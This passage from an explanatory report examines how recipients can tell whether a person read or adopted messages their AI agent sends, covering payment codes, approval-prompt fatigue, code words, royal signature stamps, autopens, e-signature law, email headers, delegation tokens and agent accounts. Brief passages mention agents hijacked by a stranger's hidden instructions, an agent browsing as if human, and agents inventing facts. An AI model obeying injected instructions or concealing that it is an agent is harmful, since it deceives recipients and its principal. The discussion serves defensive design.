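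Unlike a security key without a display, a card reader gives the customer a separate place to enter and see the details. But with certain inputs on early readers, a code the customer produced for one purpose could pass as a code for another, and banks began to issue redesigned readers in 2009. Researchers at Radboud University later found that when a Dutch bank's reader was connected to a computer by USB, malware on the computer could make it sign payments without the customer's approval.

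### Dynamic linking

Under a rule called *dynamic linking*, European payment law now requires codes of this kind for remote electronic payments, with some exemptions. Article 5 of the regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) requires the bank to tell the payer the amount and the payee, and to generate a code specific to both. Any change to either must make the code invalid. The bank must also protect the information it shows the payer from tampering. The regulation lets banks choose the technology, such as one-time passwords or digital signatures.

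A text message can give the payer everything she needs to check a payment. A question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA) describes a bank that texts the customer the amount, information about the payee and the code together, so she can check the details before using the code. A message containing only "Your code is 482913" would not let her do this.

A linked code protects only the details it covers. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the list of payees, so it alone may not reveal a change in how much each payee gets. Similarly, if Ruth approves a bank prompt for a £2,000 deposit to her builder, she has confirmed the deposit but not the terms of the job.

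A request for confirmation has to specify exactly what the person is confirming. The amount and payee are usually enough for a payment, but any word in a statement may matter, so the builder should quote Ruth's whole email, with its date and intended recipient. If he asks her to confirm "your email about the roof" and her agent has sent two, they may be thinking of different ones.

Seeing the right amount and account number doesn't protect a customer who approves a payment because a caller posing as her bank told her to. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved new payment rules on 1 December that would make banks refund such customers within 15 business days, subject to conditions. The rules would also extend to every transfer the check that a payee's name matches the account number. Berryman's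 *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December.

Ruth faces a similar risk when someone phones to "confirm" the roof. She can hang up and call the builder on the number she already has. The builder needs only her answer, so a caller who asks for a password or login code is not making a genuine check.

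### Who writes the question

The exact wording a person is asked to confirm also has to come from someone other than the agent. Suppose the agent has emailed the builder a go-ahead for the roof at £6,900 and also writes the prompt on Ruth's phone, which reads "Confirm the roof at £6,400?" She taps "Approve" on a phone the agent can't operate, but she has approved only the agent's description of the email.

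The builder can avoid this by quoting from the message he received. A signing service can do this automatically by copying the stored text into the prompt instead of letting the agent summarise it. Kodathala and colleagues found that approvers did far better when trusted software, rather than the agent, wrote the text they read. Their approvers were simulations and language models, so it is unknown how much this would help people.

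### Delay and prompt fatigue

*DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) measured how long phone prompts take, using nine months of login records from 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine. Excluding the slowest 5% of responses, the average was 7.8 seconds. About 4% of logins failed because the user didn't complete the prompt. The 57 users in a follow-up survey generally found the system easy to use but annoying.

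Nearly all of these users were students who had just tried to log in, so they were expecting the prompt. But Ruth may be in a meeting when the builder's question arrives, and he may wait all afternoon for an answer. At the students' speed, answering even 40 prompts a day would take her only about five minutes. The bigger problem is that she would become less attentive as the prompts accumulate.

The best measurements of this effect come from coding agents, which ask for permission before they run commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each did a coding task that included one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command.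 Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than Ruth would about her roof. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Such a check may well prevent more damage than a tired person does, but it can't show a recipient that the principal adopted a statement, because the principal hasn't seen it.

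The testers' results suggest roughly how reliable a habitual "yes" is. Suppose the builder sends Ruth 100 statements to confirm. She would stand by 90 of them if she read them, and she always approves those 90. The table shows how many of the statements she approves she would stand by.

| Share of the ten bad statements that Ruth catches | Chance that she would stand by a confirmed statement |
|---|---|
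| 0% (she approves everything) | 0.90 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 0.90 |
| 13.6% (testers overall) | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.99 |

At the testers' rates, the builder learns almost nothing from her approval, even though it comes through a channel that the agent can't touch.

Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This gap is consistent with people paying more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones, though plans may also contain more to disagree with.

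Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents. Only three read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users chose because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

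Robb may have chosen "Allow Always" for a similar reason, and designers can easily misread such choices. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If an agent stopped asking Ruth about prices because she had approved the last 20, it might be treating her tiredness as permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys approval designs, finds that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do unchecked.

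### Recipients who do not ask

A second channel also helps only if the recipient uses it, and skipping the call is reasonable for small matters. Suppose the builder thinks there is a 2% chance that Ruth wouldn't stand by an email. If the email orders £2,500 of slates that he can't return, his expected loss is £50, which is enough to justify a phone call. If it approves a £20 box of nails, his expected loss is 40 pence, and he will probably buy them without calling.

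But he makes this calculation only if it occurs to him that Ruth may not have written the email, and Zhu and Molnar's experiments suggest it usually won't. Asking can also be awkward, because "Did you really write this?" may sound like an accusation.

Some recipients have no second channel. Usman, the buyer in the Muse case, knew Robb only through Marketplace, so even a phone number for Robb would have had to come from Muse.

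Ruth and her builder know each other, so they can agree in person that he will phone her before acting on any new price or change of bank details. He then doesn't need to be suspicious before he calls, and she won't take the call as an insult. If only those two changes require him to phone, she'll get few enough calls to pay attention to each one.

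## When the principal tells the agent to use the marker

Ruth may get tired of even a few calls. She could tell her agent to end every email with "heron", read it the printed list of codes, or let it answer her phone. The builder's precautions would then fail without any theft, because codes and keys can't keep out an agent that has their owner's help.

She trusts the agent to settle the roof work, and an unmarked email causes a delay while the builder checks. But she hasn't read the email, and he takes "heron" to mean that she has, including the sentence about scaffolding in front of her door.

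### How a marker wears out

The builder values the marker because it shows that Ruth gave the email some attention. He acts on marked emails sooner and asks fewer questions about them, so Ruth has a reason to want the marker on all her emails, including those she has no time to read. The temptation to mark unread emails may be stronger in private life. Zhu and Molnar's participants thought far less of Alex when they believed a chatbot had generated the email, so senders who made no personal effort benefit most from appearing to have made some.

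At first, the agent's marked emails pass as Ruth's. Then the builder finds out, perhaps because Ruth comes home to scaffolding she knew nothing about. He begins to doubt marked emails from other customers too, since he can't tell which of them have also told their agents to use the marker.

Suppose all his customers use the same kind of marker and match Ruth's figures from the earlier example, with 270 marked messages of their own for every 700 that an agent writes. Most customers keep the marker from their agents, but a share *f* of them have their agents put it on everything. The chance that a marked message is the customer's own is then

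270 / (270 + 700*f*)

| Share of customers who have handed over the marker (*f*) | Chance that a marked message is the customer's own |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.79 |
| 25% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.28 |

If one customer in ten hands the marker to their agent, those customers' accounts send about 29% of all marked messages, because agents write so many. The other customers still mark only their own messages, but a builder who can't tell the two groups apart should give each marked message only a 0.79 chance of having been written by the customer. Each customer who hands over the marker gets all of the convenience, but most of the resulting loss of trust affects other customers.

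A marker that only two people use is more likely to stay reliable. Nobody but Ruth can make "heron" less reliable, and the builder can judge it by his own experience of her.

### Louis XIV's handwriting

Powerful people let others use their markers long before software agents existed. The Duke of Saint-Simon, a courtier at Versailles whose memoirs are on Project Gutenberg in English, describes a secretary named Rose, who died in 1701 after holding an office known as "the pen" for nearly fifty years. Rose imitated Louis XIV's handwriting so well that nobody could tell the two apart, and he wrote the letters that the King should have written himself but would not take the trouble to. Saint-Simon calls the holder of this office a "public forger", who does "what would cost anybody else his life".

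Rose also chose the words, and Saint-Simon thought no one could make a great king speak with more dignity. But the King signed every letter. Although the handwriting falsely suggested that Louis had written the letters, his signature was still some evidence that he adopted their contents, if he read what he signed.

A letter in the King's own hand was presumably an honour because it seemed to have taken him some time. Saint-Simon adds that other sovereigns, and even generals, also employed secretaries to imitate their handwriting, so a well-informed recipient would have had to discount the handwriting equally on every letter, including any that Louis really had written.

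### Henry VIII's stamp

Henry VIII disliked signing papers. According to The National Archives' *Signatures by Stamp, Henry VIII*, officers of his Privy Chamber began using a "dry stamp" instead in September 1545, which pressed the outline of his signature into the paper for someone to ink in. Nine years earlier, Parliament had made it high treason to counterfeit his signature.

To guard against misuse, the officers listed everything they had stamped in a monthly register, which the King checked and signed by hand. He had authorised the stamping in general, and by signing the register he took responsibility for each item on it. But a register entry doesn't show the full text of a document, and a monthly check can't stop a document that has already taken effect.

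The stamp's keepers were Anthony Denny, a favourite of the King, and Denny's brother-in-law John Gates. They also used it on the King's will (Kleineke, 2017, *Mutton addressed as Stamp (or, the precursors of the electronic signature)*). Parliament had allowed Henry to settle the succession by a will "signed with your most gracious hand", a phrase that *The Will of King Edward the Sixth, and His Devise* quotes from one of the acts. Henry's will passed over the descendants of his sister Margaret, Queen of Scots. This gave supporters of a Stuart succession a reason to argue that the stamped will had not been signed by the King's hand, and the controversy revived under Elizabeth I.

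People also suspected that somebody had altered or replaced the will after Henry died. *Reconsidering Henry VIII's Wills, Written and Unwritten* (Head, 2025) argues that Henry had settled its terms by 30 December 1546, about a month before his death, and that the will was stamped in his presence. If so, he had adopted the will, however one interprets the word "hand".

The suspicion was hard to dispel because some of the people who could vouch for the stamp also controlled it. The Anne Boleyn Files, a popular history site, lists eleven witnesses to the will. Two of them, John Gates and William Clerk, had permission to use the stamp. A signature in Henry's own handwriting would have been evidence that didn't depend on either man's word.

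Henry's son Edward VI became king at nine, and his uncle, Lord Protector Somerset, took charge of a stamp of the boy's signature. The auction house Lyon & Turnbull describes a letter that Somerset stamped while raising cavalry for a campaign against Scotland. Nobody would have believed that the letter came from Edward, but the stamp still carried royal authority. A marker that no longer shows the principal's attention can still convey the principal's authority, as long as everybody knows that it shows nothing more.

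In 1624 Sir Edward Coke, a former Speaker of the House of Commons, attacked the lord treasurer in the House for letting a stamp of his signature go on official letters. Peter Mutton, a new member, defended the practice by saying that "he had heard before he was born" that people used stamps. Kleineke reports that the House laughed and hissed, and that Coke called Mutton "Sir Peter Stamp".

### The presidential autopen

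An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature. The US Constitution says that a president who approves a bill "shall sign it", and in 2005 the White House asked whether a subordinate could do this with an autopen. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature* (2005) that someone else may apply the signature once the president has personally decided to approve the bill. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does “Sign” Mean?* discusses an occasion when President Obama was abroad and planned to have a bill signed this way.

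The opinion relies on a rule that English and American courts had followed for centuries, which lets a person authorise someone else to sign for them. In 1701 an English judge held that if a man authorises another to write his name on a bill of exchange, it is the same as if he had written it himself. Most courts required an agent to sign a deed in the principal's name, and treated a deed signed only in the agent's own name as void. By that standard, an agent that signs Ruth's name for her is doing what it should. The builder would have learned more from a practice that an Illinois court described in 1827, in which the agent signed the principal's name and then added his own, "as agent".

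The courts set stricter requirements for more important documents. The table summarises the rules that the Office of Legal Counsel collected and its own conclusion about bills.

| Document | When somebody else could apply the signature | What had to come from the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | In the principal's absence | Permission, which could be spoken or merely implied |
| Deed under seal | In the principal's absence | Permission that was itself under seal |
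| Deed under seal | In the principal's presence | A spoken or implied direction |
| Will disposing of land | Only in the principal's presence | An express direction, with three or four witnesses |
| Act of Congress | In the president's absence | A personal decision to approve that bill |

An agent signing an ordinary contract could also decide its terms. A president's subordinate has no such discretion over a bill, because approving one is a personal act, "like the vote of a Senator", as an attorney general said in 1855.

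The Justice Department's earlier opinions show how the safeguards loosened. In 1824 Attorney General William Wirt allowed a Treasury Secretary who was too ill to write to use a stamp, provided that he kept it himself and either applied it or had somebody apply it in front of him. Wirt also assumed that the Secretary could see well enough that "one paper cannot be passed upon him for another". Ruth faces that danger of substitution when she touches a security key that has no screen.

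Later opinions accepted an official's specific instructions in place of his presence. In 1917 the department let a government printer engrave the Farm Loan Commissioner's signature on numbered bonds, as long as each signature was his "conscious and deliberate act". In 1954 it suggested that the president sign one memorandum naming a group of new marshals, after which staff could put a copy of his signature on each marshal's commission. His handwritten signature on the memorandum would cover the whole list, much as one signed merge covers fifty commits.

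The autopen became a political issue in March 2025, when President Trump declared that pardons Joe Biden had issued with one were void. In July, Biden told the *New York Times* that he had made every clemency decision himself. But for large groups, he had approved the criteria rather than each name. In this report's terms, he had adopted the criteria and authorised his staff to apply them. Under the 1954 memorandum, he would have adopted a list of names.

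Neither opinion settles the matter, because the 1954 advice was about commissions and the 2005 opinion was about bills. The Constitution requires a signature on a bill but doesn't mention one for a pardon. A record of what Biden decided and when would be better evidence than a handwritten signature on every warrant, since he could have signed them all without reading them.

Trump said at the time that his own White House might use an autopen to answer a young person's letter. That makes sense if only legal weight matters, because the reply has no legal effect. But the reply's only value to the child is that the president seems to have spent a moment on it.

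### What the law asks now

Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under it, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. Either side may prove this in any way, including by showing how reliable a security procedure is. The Act also covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or saw the terms.

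If Ruth lived in Ohio, told her agent to accept any price under £7,000 for the roof and let it add "heron", she would probably have a contract at £6,400. The code word would help the builder prove that the email came from her side, and not having read it would be no defence. A price of £7,500 would be a harder case, because it would depend on how far her permission went and how much of it the builder could reasonably assume. The act's drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. In their comments they foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce more independent ones, and they left those to the courts. They also excluded wills, so the act would not cover a case like Henry VIII's.

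The European Union's eIDAS regulation grades signatures by strength. An "advanced" signature must identify the signer, reveal any later change to the text, and be made with a key that the signer can, with a high level of confidence, use under their "sole control". A "qualified" signature must also be made with a certified device and have a certificate from an approved provider. The device must not alter the text or prevent the signer from seeing it before signing. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

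Under eIDAS, only a human being can sign. A company applies an electronic seal instead, and an advanced seal requires only "control", not "sole control". A company can easily meet that requirement when an automated system sends out its invoices, but a private person like Ruth has no equivalent of the seal.

If Ruth gives her agent the PIN, it isn't obvious whether she still has sole control. The wording concerns what the signer is able to do, so one could read it as a requirement for the equipment, which Ruth's still meets. Or one could say that she gave up sole control when she shared the PIN. The builder sees the same valid signature either way. If he relied on it in good faith, Ruth would have a weak argument for escaping the contract because of her own carelessness.

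### Authorised words and testimony

Office practice matches the law here. A manager who signs a letter her assistant drafted regards it as her own, and so do its recipients. Joseph Story, the nineteenth-century US Supreme Court justice whose treatise the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, wrote that competent people may do through others almost anything they may do themselves. He thought business, illness and distance made this necessary.

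The rule also protects people who can't make the usual marks. In 1816 a Kentucky court refused to require written authority for agents, because that would have prevented anyone unable to write from making a binding contract. Wirt worried that the public might lose an able officer because of a disabled right hand. Today, someone who writes through an agent because they have a disability or are working in a second language could fairly make the same argument against a recipient who accepts only words written without help.

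Others think that words a person has merely authorised lack something. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, a 2026 announcement from the online forum LessWrong, treats writing as a kind of testimony. It argues that readers care about the thinking that produced the words, and that a language model's text has no such thinking behind it. The text therefore can't replace a person's own words, and people shouldn't share it as though someone had written it. The moderators add that the argument holds even for readers who reject the claim about language models, because somebody other than the author still produced the text. An author who is asked why they are so confident of some point may have to admit that they didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, aren't that confident. LessWrong now requires users to put language model text in marked blocks.

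A regular contributor objected in the comments that the rule would cover several of his popular posts. He dictates a draft, has a model tidy it and then edits the result. He offered to declare that he stood by the content "as much as if I'd written it myself". One commenter replied that people can't be trusted to judge this correctly, especially as models become more persuasive, and that even experienced users had been getting it wrong. Another asked what use the policy was if the forum didn't trust its users.

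LessWrong's moderators nevertheless told the contributor that his posts were fine. He wasn't worried that a question about one of his claims would reveal that he didn't endorse it, and lightly edited dictation was acceptable in any case. In practice, they settled for a demanding form of adoption, in which the person can answer for every sentence. An earlier version of the policy had called for at least one minute of work per 50 words of AI-assisted text, or 12 minutes for a 600-word post, though a reader can't check whether the writer spent that long.

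Which view is right depends on the statement. Ruth accepts a price by saying so, and she can do that through somebody else, as people have for centuries. The builder doesn't need to know what was in her mind. But "I've read the part about the scaffolding" is a claim about Ruth, and her advance permission can't make it true. Robb's permission couldn't have made "Yep, I'm here!" true either. Apologies and condolences also mostly report something about the sender.

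### Making a marker harder to hand over

A marker that needs Ruth's body is harder to give away than a code word, because she can't send a touch to the agent in a chat. A security key that requires a touch makes her come to the desk each time. She could still leave the key with her son or fix a small motor to it, and the autopen shows that people do build machines to make bodily marks when they need enough of them. Most people won't go to that trouble for a roof. The requirement also shuts out some people who can't easily make the gesture, just as a handwriting requirement shut out Wirt's Secretary.

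Cryptographers have worked on the related problem of how to stop people from lending out digital credentials, such as a subscription or proof of age. A secret is easy to copy, so they looked for ways to make users lose something by sharing it. In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya described two such methods. In both, a user has one master secret and can't use any credential without it.

- The user encrypts something valuable from outside the system, such as the key to a bank account, so that the master secret unlocks it. The user then publishes the encrypted version, with a proof that it contains what it should. A friend who borrows the master secret to use the subscription can also empty the account.
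- The user does the same with all their other credentials, so that lending one means lending every one of them.

Either scheme would make Ruth hesitate to give her signing key to a neighbour, but might not make her hesitate to give it to her agent. She may already let the agent into her bank account, in which case the schemes give her no further reason to withhold the key. They also don't stop her from keeping the key and signing whatever the agent gives her, because nobody else learns the secret. And if she does share the key and a stranger's hidden instructions reach the agent, she could lose her savings as well as her good name with the builder.

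*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a similar incentive in its proposal for companies that people own and AI systems run. Each company would act only through a digital certificate, and an AI with broad use of the certificate could spend the company's money. The AI managers would therefore have a strong reason to share broad use only with systems whose goals match theirs. The certificate would always lead back to a human owner, who might have to answer for any harm. But it can't show that the owner saw any particular decision, because the owner gives it to an AI manager at the outset.

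Ruth could also promise never to let the agent use "heron". Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on AI agents at Amazon Web Services, has made a public promise of this kind. In *Is this blog written by AI?*, he states that AI writes none of the blog's prose, because he wants readers to know that he understands and owns what he publishes. He is happy for AI to write almost all of the blog's code. He names no penalty for breaking the promise, but a reader who caught him doing so would have reason to doubt the rest of the blog.

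A promise with a penalty deters Ruth from letting the agent mark an email if the penalty, multiplied by the chance that the builder finds out, is more than the convenience is worth to her. If the convenience is worth £1 and he has a 2% chance of finding out, the penalty has to exceed £50. The chance may be lower than 2%, because when Ruth is happy with what the agent wrote, she has no reason to mention that she never saw it, so the builder will mostly hear about the emails that went wrong.

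Ruth can avoid the need for detection by agreeing that any email with the marker binds her, whoever put it there. The builder then doesn't have to prove how "heron" got into the email. With £6,400 at stake, Ruth also has a reason to keep the word from her agent, or at least to read what the agent marks. But the agreement would also bind her to an email that a thief had marked, so it would be unwise for a code word that a thief could find in her sent folder. It suits a hardware key much better. With either marker, the agreement can't make a statement like "I've read the part about the scaffolding" true if she hasn't read it.

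### Adoption without authorship

Suppose Ruth keeps every promise. She has never shared a code or key, she reads each email on a screen the agent can't touch, and only she marks it. The builder can then be fairly sure that she adopted the words, but, as with a touch on a security key, he still can't tell whether she composed them.

A marking procedure starts from a finished text and something only Ruth can supply, such as a secret, a touch or a spoken yes. She can supply it for any text, wherever it came from, so better cryptography wouldn't help.

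Requiring Ruth to write the words out herself doesn't solve this problem. A commenter on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* described writing something oneself as a "proof-of-work". But a letter in Ruth's handwriting would prove only the work of copying, and Ruth can copy for her agent just as Rose could for a king.

To learn who composed a text, somebody has to watch the writer compose it somewhere they can't consult an agent, such as an exam hall. Even there, a candidate can reproduce a memorised passage, and two sentences about a roof are much easier to memorise than an essay. A long, unplanned conversation in person is better evidence, because Ruth can't prepare for questions the builder hasn't thought of yet. He can learn from it whether she knows what she wants for the roof, though she may still use wording she first read in her agent's draft.

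## Labels and separate accounts for the agent

Ruth could also label only her agent's emails, with a line such as "Sent by Ruth's agent". Her builder would then treat any unlabelled email as hers. Unlike a code word, a label needs no prior arrangement, because a stranger can understand it. Zhu and Molnar's participants took a message of unstated origin for the sender's own work, so leaving Ruth's own emails unlabelled fits what people already assume. Usman had never met Robb and couldn't have shared a secret with him, but a label on "Yep, I'm here!" would have warned him.

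The weakness is that the builder now relies on what the agent does with its emails, not on what Ruth does with hers. Let *p* again be the share of messages that are her own, and let *r* be the share of the agent's messages that carry the label. If Ruth never labels her own messages,

P(own | unlabelled) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r))

| Share of the agent's messages with a label (*r*) | Chance that an unlabelled message is Ruth's, if she writes 30% | The same, if she writes 5% |
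|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Ruth forgets her code word on one email in ten, the builder makes an unnecessary phone call each time, but if the agent omits its label as often, he mistakes the agent's emails for hers and has no reason to call. Those omissions matter more as the agent handles more of her correspondence.

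Labels also do nothing about thieves. Someone who has stolen Ruth's password sends unlabelled emails, and the builder will count them as hers.

### Who adds the label

The simplest label is a sentence that Ruth tells her agent to put at the end of each email. The agent can leave this sentence out because it loses track of her instruction in a long thread, because it follows a stranger's hidden instruction to do so, or because Ruth wants credit for a thoughtful note.

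A platform can add the label instead. If the agent has its own token, the mail or chat service can identify messages sent with that token and display a notice beside each one. Rajiv Pant, who built his own agents for handling correspondence, writes in *Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence* (2026) that the connector linking his agent to the workplace chat service Slack adds a visible "sent using" tag to the messages it sends. Nothing the agent writes can remove a label like this, even if a stranger's instructions have taken the agent over.

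But an agent can bypass the interface a service provides for agents. If it opens Ruth's ordinary mail app and clicks Send, the service can't distinguish the agent's click from hers, so it can't label the message. Loosemore (2026), in *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*, describes a small test of which route an agent takes. He runs a site that gives the dates of household bin collections in Britain. It has ordinary web pages, a programming interface and a server designed for AI agents. He asked a friend in the United States to have Muse look up a date. Muse navigated the web pages like a person and didn't declare that it was an agent. This was only one request, and the site didn't need to know who was asking, but a service that labels only what arrives through its agent interface would not have labeled it.

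The company behind an agent can partly fix this by having the agent's browser sign each web request with the company's key. OpenAI did so in 2025 for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. A website can then recognise the agent even when it clicks through ordinary pages, and nobody without the key can pose as it. Signing is voluntary, so an unsigned request may still come from an agent, such as one running in Ruth's own browser. Sites could try to spot agents from how they move the mouse or type, but Condrey's experiments showed that software can imitate typing well.

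According to Loosemore, Amazon publicly cited this lack of transparency as its reason for blocking Muse. He fears an arms race between agents that pass as people and services that try to keep them out.

A platform's label can also be wrong about who composed a message, because it records only how the message was sent. If Ruth dictates an email and the agent sends it word for word, the platform still labels it as the agent's because it was sent with the agent's token. Ruth might even send a promise this way so that she can later claim the agent made it up. Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) raises a similar worry, that people will pretend to be bots to avoid blame.

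### From, Sender and "on behalf of"

Email has had a place for this sort of label for decades. The standard for email headers, RFC 5322, has a *From* field for whoever wrote the message and a separate *Sender* field for whoever transmitted it. Its example is a secretary who sends a message for another person. The secretary's address goes in Sender, and the author's goes in From. With the addresses left out, an email that Ruth dictated to her agent would begin like this:

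```
From: Ruth
Sender: Ruth's agent
```

If the agent composed the email, this header is technically wrong, because the standard reserves From for authors. The agent belongs in From, and no field is left for the person who gave it permission. The standard does allow several authors in From if Sender names the one who sent the message. Ruth and her agent could use this option for an email they wrote together, but it is so rarely used that some mail servers treat such messages as suspicious.

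The sending software fills in both the From and Sender fields, so an agent that controls it can name Ruth in From and omit Sender. A mail provider can prevent this by filling in Sender itself. Even then, the builder's mail app may not display Sender, since many apps show only a name and a photograph.

Office mail systems can show or hide the fact that a delegate sent a message. In Microsoft's Exchange, a manager can give an assistant permission to "send on behalf", which shows recipients both names, or to "send as", which shows only the manager's. If the assistant has both permissions, recipients see only the manager's name. Gmail lets people who share their mailbox with a delegate choose whether recipients see the delegate's address.

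These settings date from a time when the delegate was a colleague. "Send as" did little harm then because the colleague knew what the manager would and wouldn't say. For an agent, "send on behalf" is the better default, but it works only if the agent logs in as a delegate. People often connect an agent directly to their own mailbox instead because that takes fewer steps.

### Tokens that name both parties

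When one program calls another over the internet, the token it sends can carry the equivalent of From and Sender. OAuth is the common standard for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password. Its token exchange extension, RFC 8693, covers a program that acts for somebody else. The program sends the login server a token representing Ruth and, optionally, one representing itself, and the server returns a new token for the task.

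The extension distinguishes two kinds of result. With *impersonation*, the new token names only Ruth, and a service that receives it can't distinguish the agent from her. With *delegation*, the token names both of them. A delegation token for Ruth's agent might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "example-login-server",
  "aud": "example-mail",
  "exp": 1796662800,
  "scope": "send-mail",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": { "sub": "ruths-agent" }
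}
```

The first two lines name the login server that issued the token and the service it is for. The expiry time, given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 5 p.m. on 7 December 2026. "Scope" limits what the holder may do. "Sub", short for subject, identifies the person whose rights the token carries, and "act" identifies the actor using them.

The login server normally signs the token, so the mail service will reject it if the agent deletes the "act" line. This makes it stronger than a Sender field that the agent writes itself.

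If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the server can nest one "act" entry inside another. The outermost entry identifies the current actor, and the inner ones identify earlier actors. Services should base access decisions only on Ruth and the current actor. Another entry in Ruth's token, "may_act", can list the programs allowed to act for her, so a login server can refuse an agent that isn't listed.

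Machines exchange this information with each other, but the builder sees only "Ruth" at the top of the email unless the mail service also shows him the actor. The token records only that Ruth authorised this agent to send mail until five o'clock, so she may never have seen the email about the roof.

### Accounts that belong to the agent

Another solution is to give the agent its own account instead of letting it use Ruth's. Anthropic does this in Claude Tag, a version of Claude that teams can call on in Slack. In shared channels and group messages, Claude posts as the Claude app. When it proposes code changes on GitHub, they appear under the Claude GitHub App, with a link to the Slack thread they came from. Elsewhere, Claude uses service accounts that an administrator sets up.

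Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning "act as the user" in these settings. Agents now respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. When three engineers and a product manager are all directing Claude, it is also unclear whose permissions it should use. Separate accounts also produce a clear record of the agent's actions, and an administrator can cut off the agent everywhere by withdrawing one identity.

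Giving the agent a separate account can weaken access control. A channel member who can't open a code repository may still be able to get Claude to read it, if the administrator has given that channel's Claude permission. Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary. A label on the result would show colleagues that Claude had fetched the information, but not whether the person who asked should have had it.

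In one-to-one messages, Claude Tag uses the user's identity instead of its own. It works through the user's connected accounts, and other systems attribute the results to the user, except that code changes still appear under Claude's name. In a shared channel, Claude can also use someone's personal connection for a task if that person agrees, and it then works under their name. Anthropic recommends one-to-one messages for personal work such as email drafts. So even though Anthropic has thought hard about giving agents their own names, its agent uses the person's name for the private correspondence that Ruth's builder cares about.

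OpenAI draws a similar line with dots, the always-on agents it launched on 29 September. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls a personal dot "an extension of you". Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, contrasts it with the specialist dots that OpenAI is piloting with companies, each of which has "its own identity, credentials, and access to the systems it needs". (Reynar's company sells a competing kind of assistant.)

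According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), a personal dot has its own computer but works across the apps that its owner connects, so it doesn't necessarily have its own accounts. If the owner connects their own mailbox, mail that the dot sends from it will presumably carry the owner's address, and the recipient would need a label to know that the dot sent it. In one example that Reynar repeats from OpenAI, a tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it. Leaving that invoice unlabelled would mislead nobody about anything important, because the tester had made it his own by approving it. An unlabelled message sent under a standing rule could mislead the recipient, because the owner wouldn't have approved that particular message.

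Ruth could create a separate address for her agent herself. If the agent can read her mailbox but can't send from it, recipients can again tell that an email from her own address didn't come from the agent. A footer can't guarantee this, because the agent could leave it out. Many mail services let users grant reading and sending separately, and a personal dot's background searches use read-only tools.

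Ruth has to tell the builder which new address is really her agent's, ideally in person, because anybody can open an account and call it "Ruth's agent". She also has to tell him what the agent may agree to.

*When the Senders Are Machines* describes how an AI agent called Christopher emailed Kgomo on 8 September about the market for a publishing tool and offered him a short memo. The email disclosed that its sender was an AI agent and linked the agent to a service whose agents can have their own addresses. Kgomo still couldn't tell whether a person was using software to contact him or the software had decided to make the approach, or who would take responsibility if he answered. A group of large banks has proposed, as a principle for AI purchases, that everyone involved should know when an AI agent is taking part and "on whose behalf" it is acting.

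### What a label should tell the recipient

The builder can't tell from an "AI-generated" label whether Ruth has read the email. Slack's *Agent design* recommends that developers label actions "on behalf of [user]", so that recipients know a person authorised the action and an agent performed it. If the user hasn't reviewed something the agent created, developers should add a second notice to show this, so that recipients know the user hasn't adopted it. With both labels, Ruth's builder would have known most of what he needed to know about the sentence on scaffolding.

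Both notices depend on the agent's software being right. When Ruth asked only for quotes and the agent accepted one, it would have mistakenly sent the acceptance "on behalf of Ruth". If the agent sent an old draft that Ruth had written and then decided not to send, the second notice wouldn't appear, because the text isn't AI-generated.

Pant wanted labels for a simpler purpose, to show recipients whose words they were reading. Earlier in his career, he worked with executives who had four levels of involvement in their letters. An executive wrote some letters himself and dictated others. For some, he gave only an instruction, such as to decline a date warmly, and his staff wrote the letter. Staff also answered some letters in his name without his seeing them. None of these letters carried a disclaimer. Pant decided that his agent's messages needed one because AI agents sometimes invent facts,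 which trained staff almost never did, and an invented fact under his name would make people trust his real messages less.

His first labels recorded which checks a message had passed. They became too complicated, and no recipient wanted to know. He replaced them with three "lanes":

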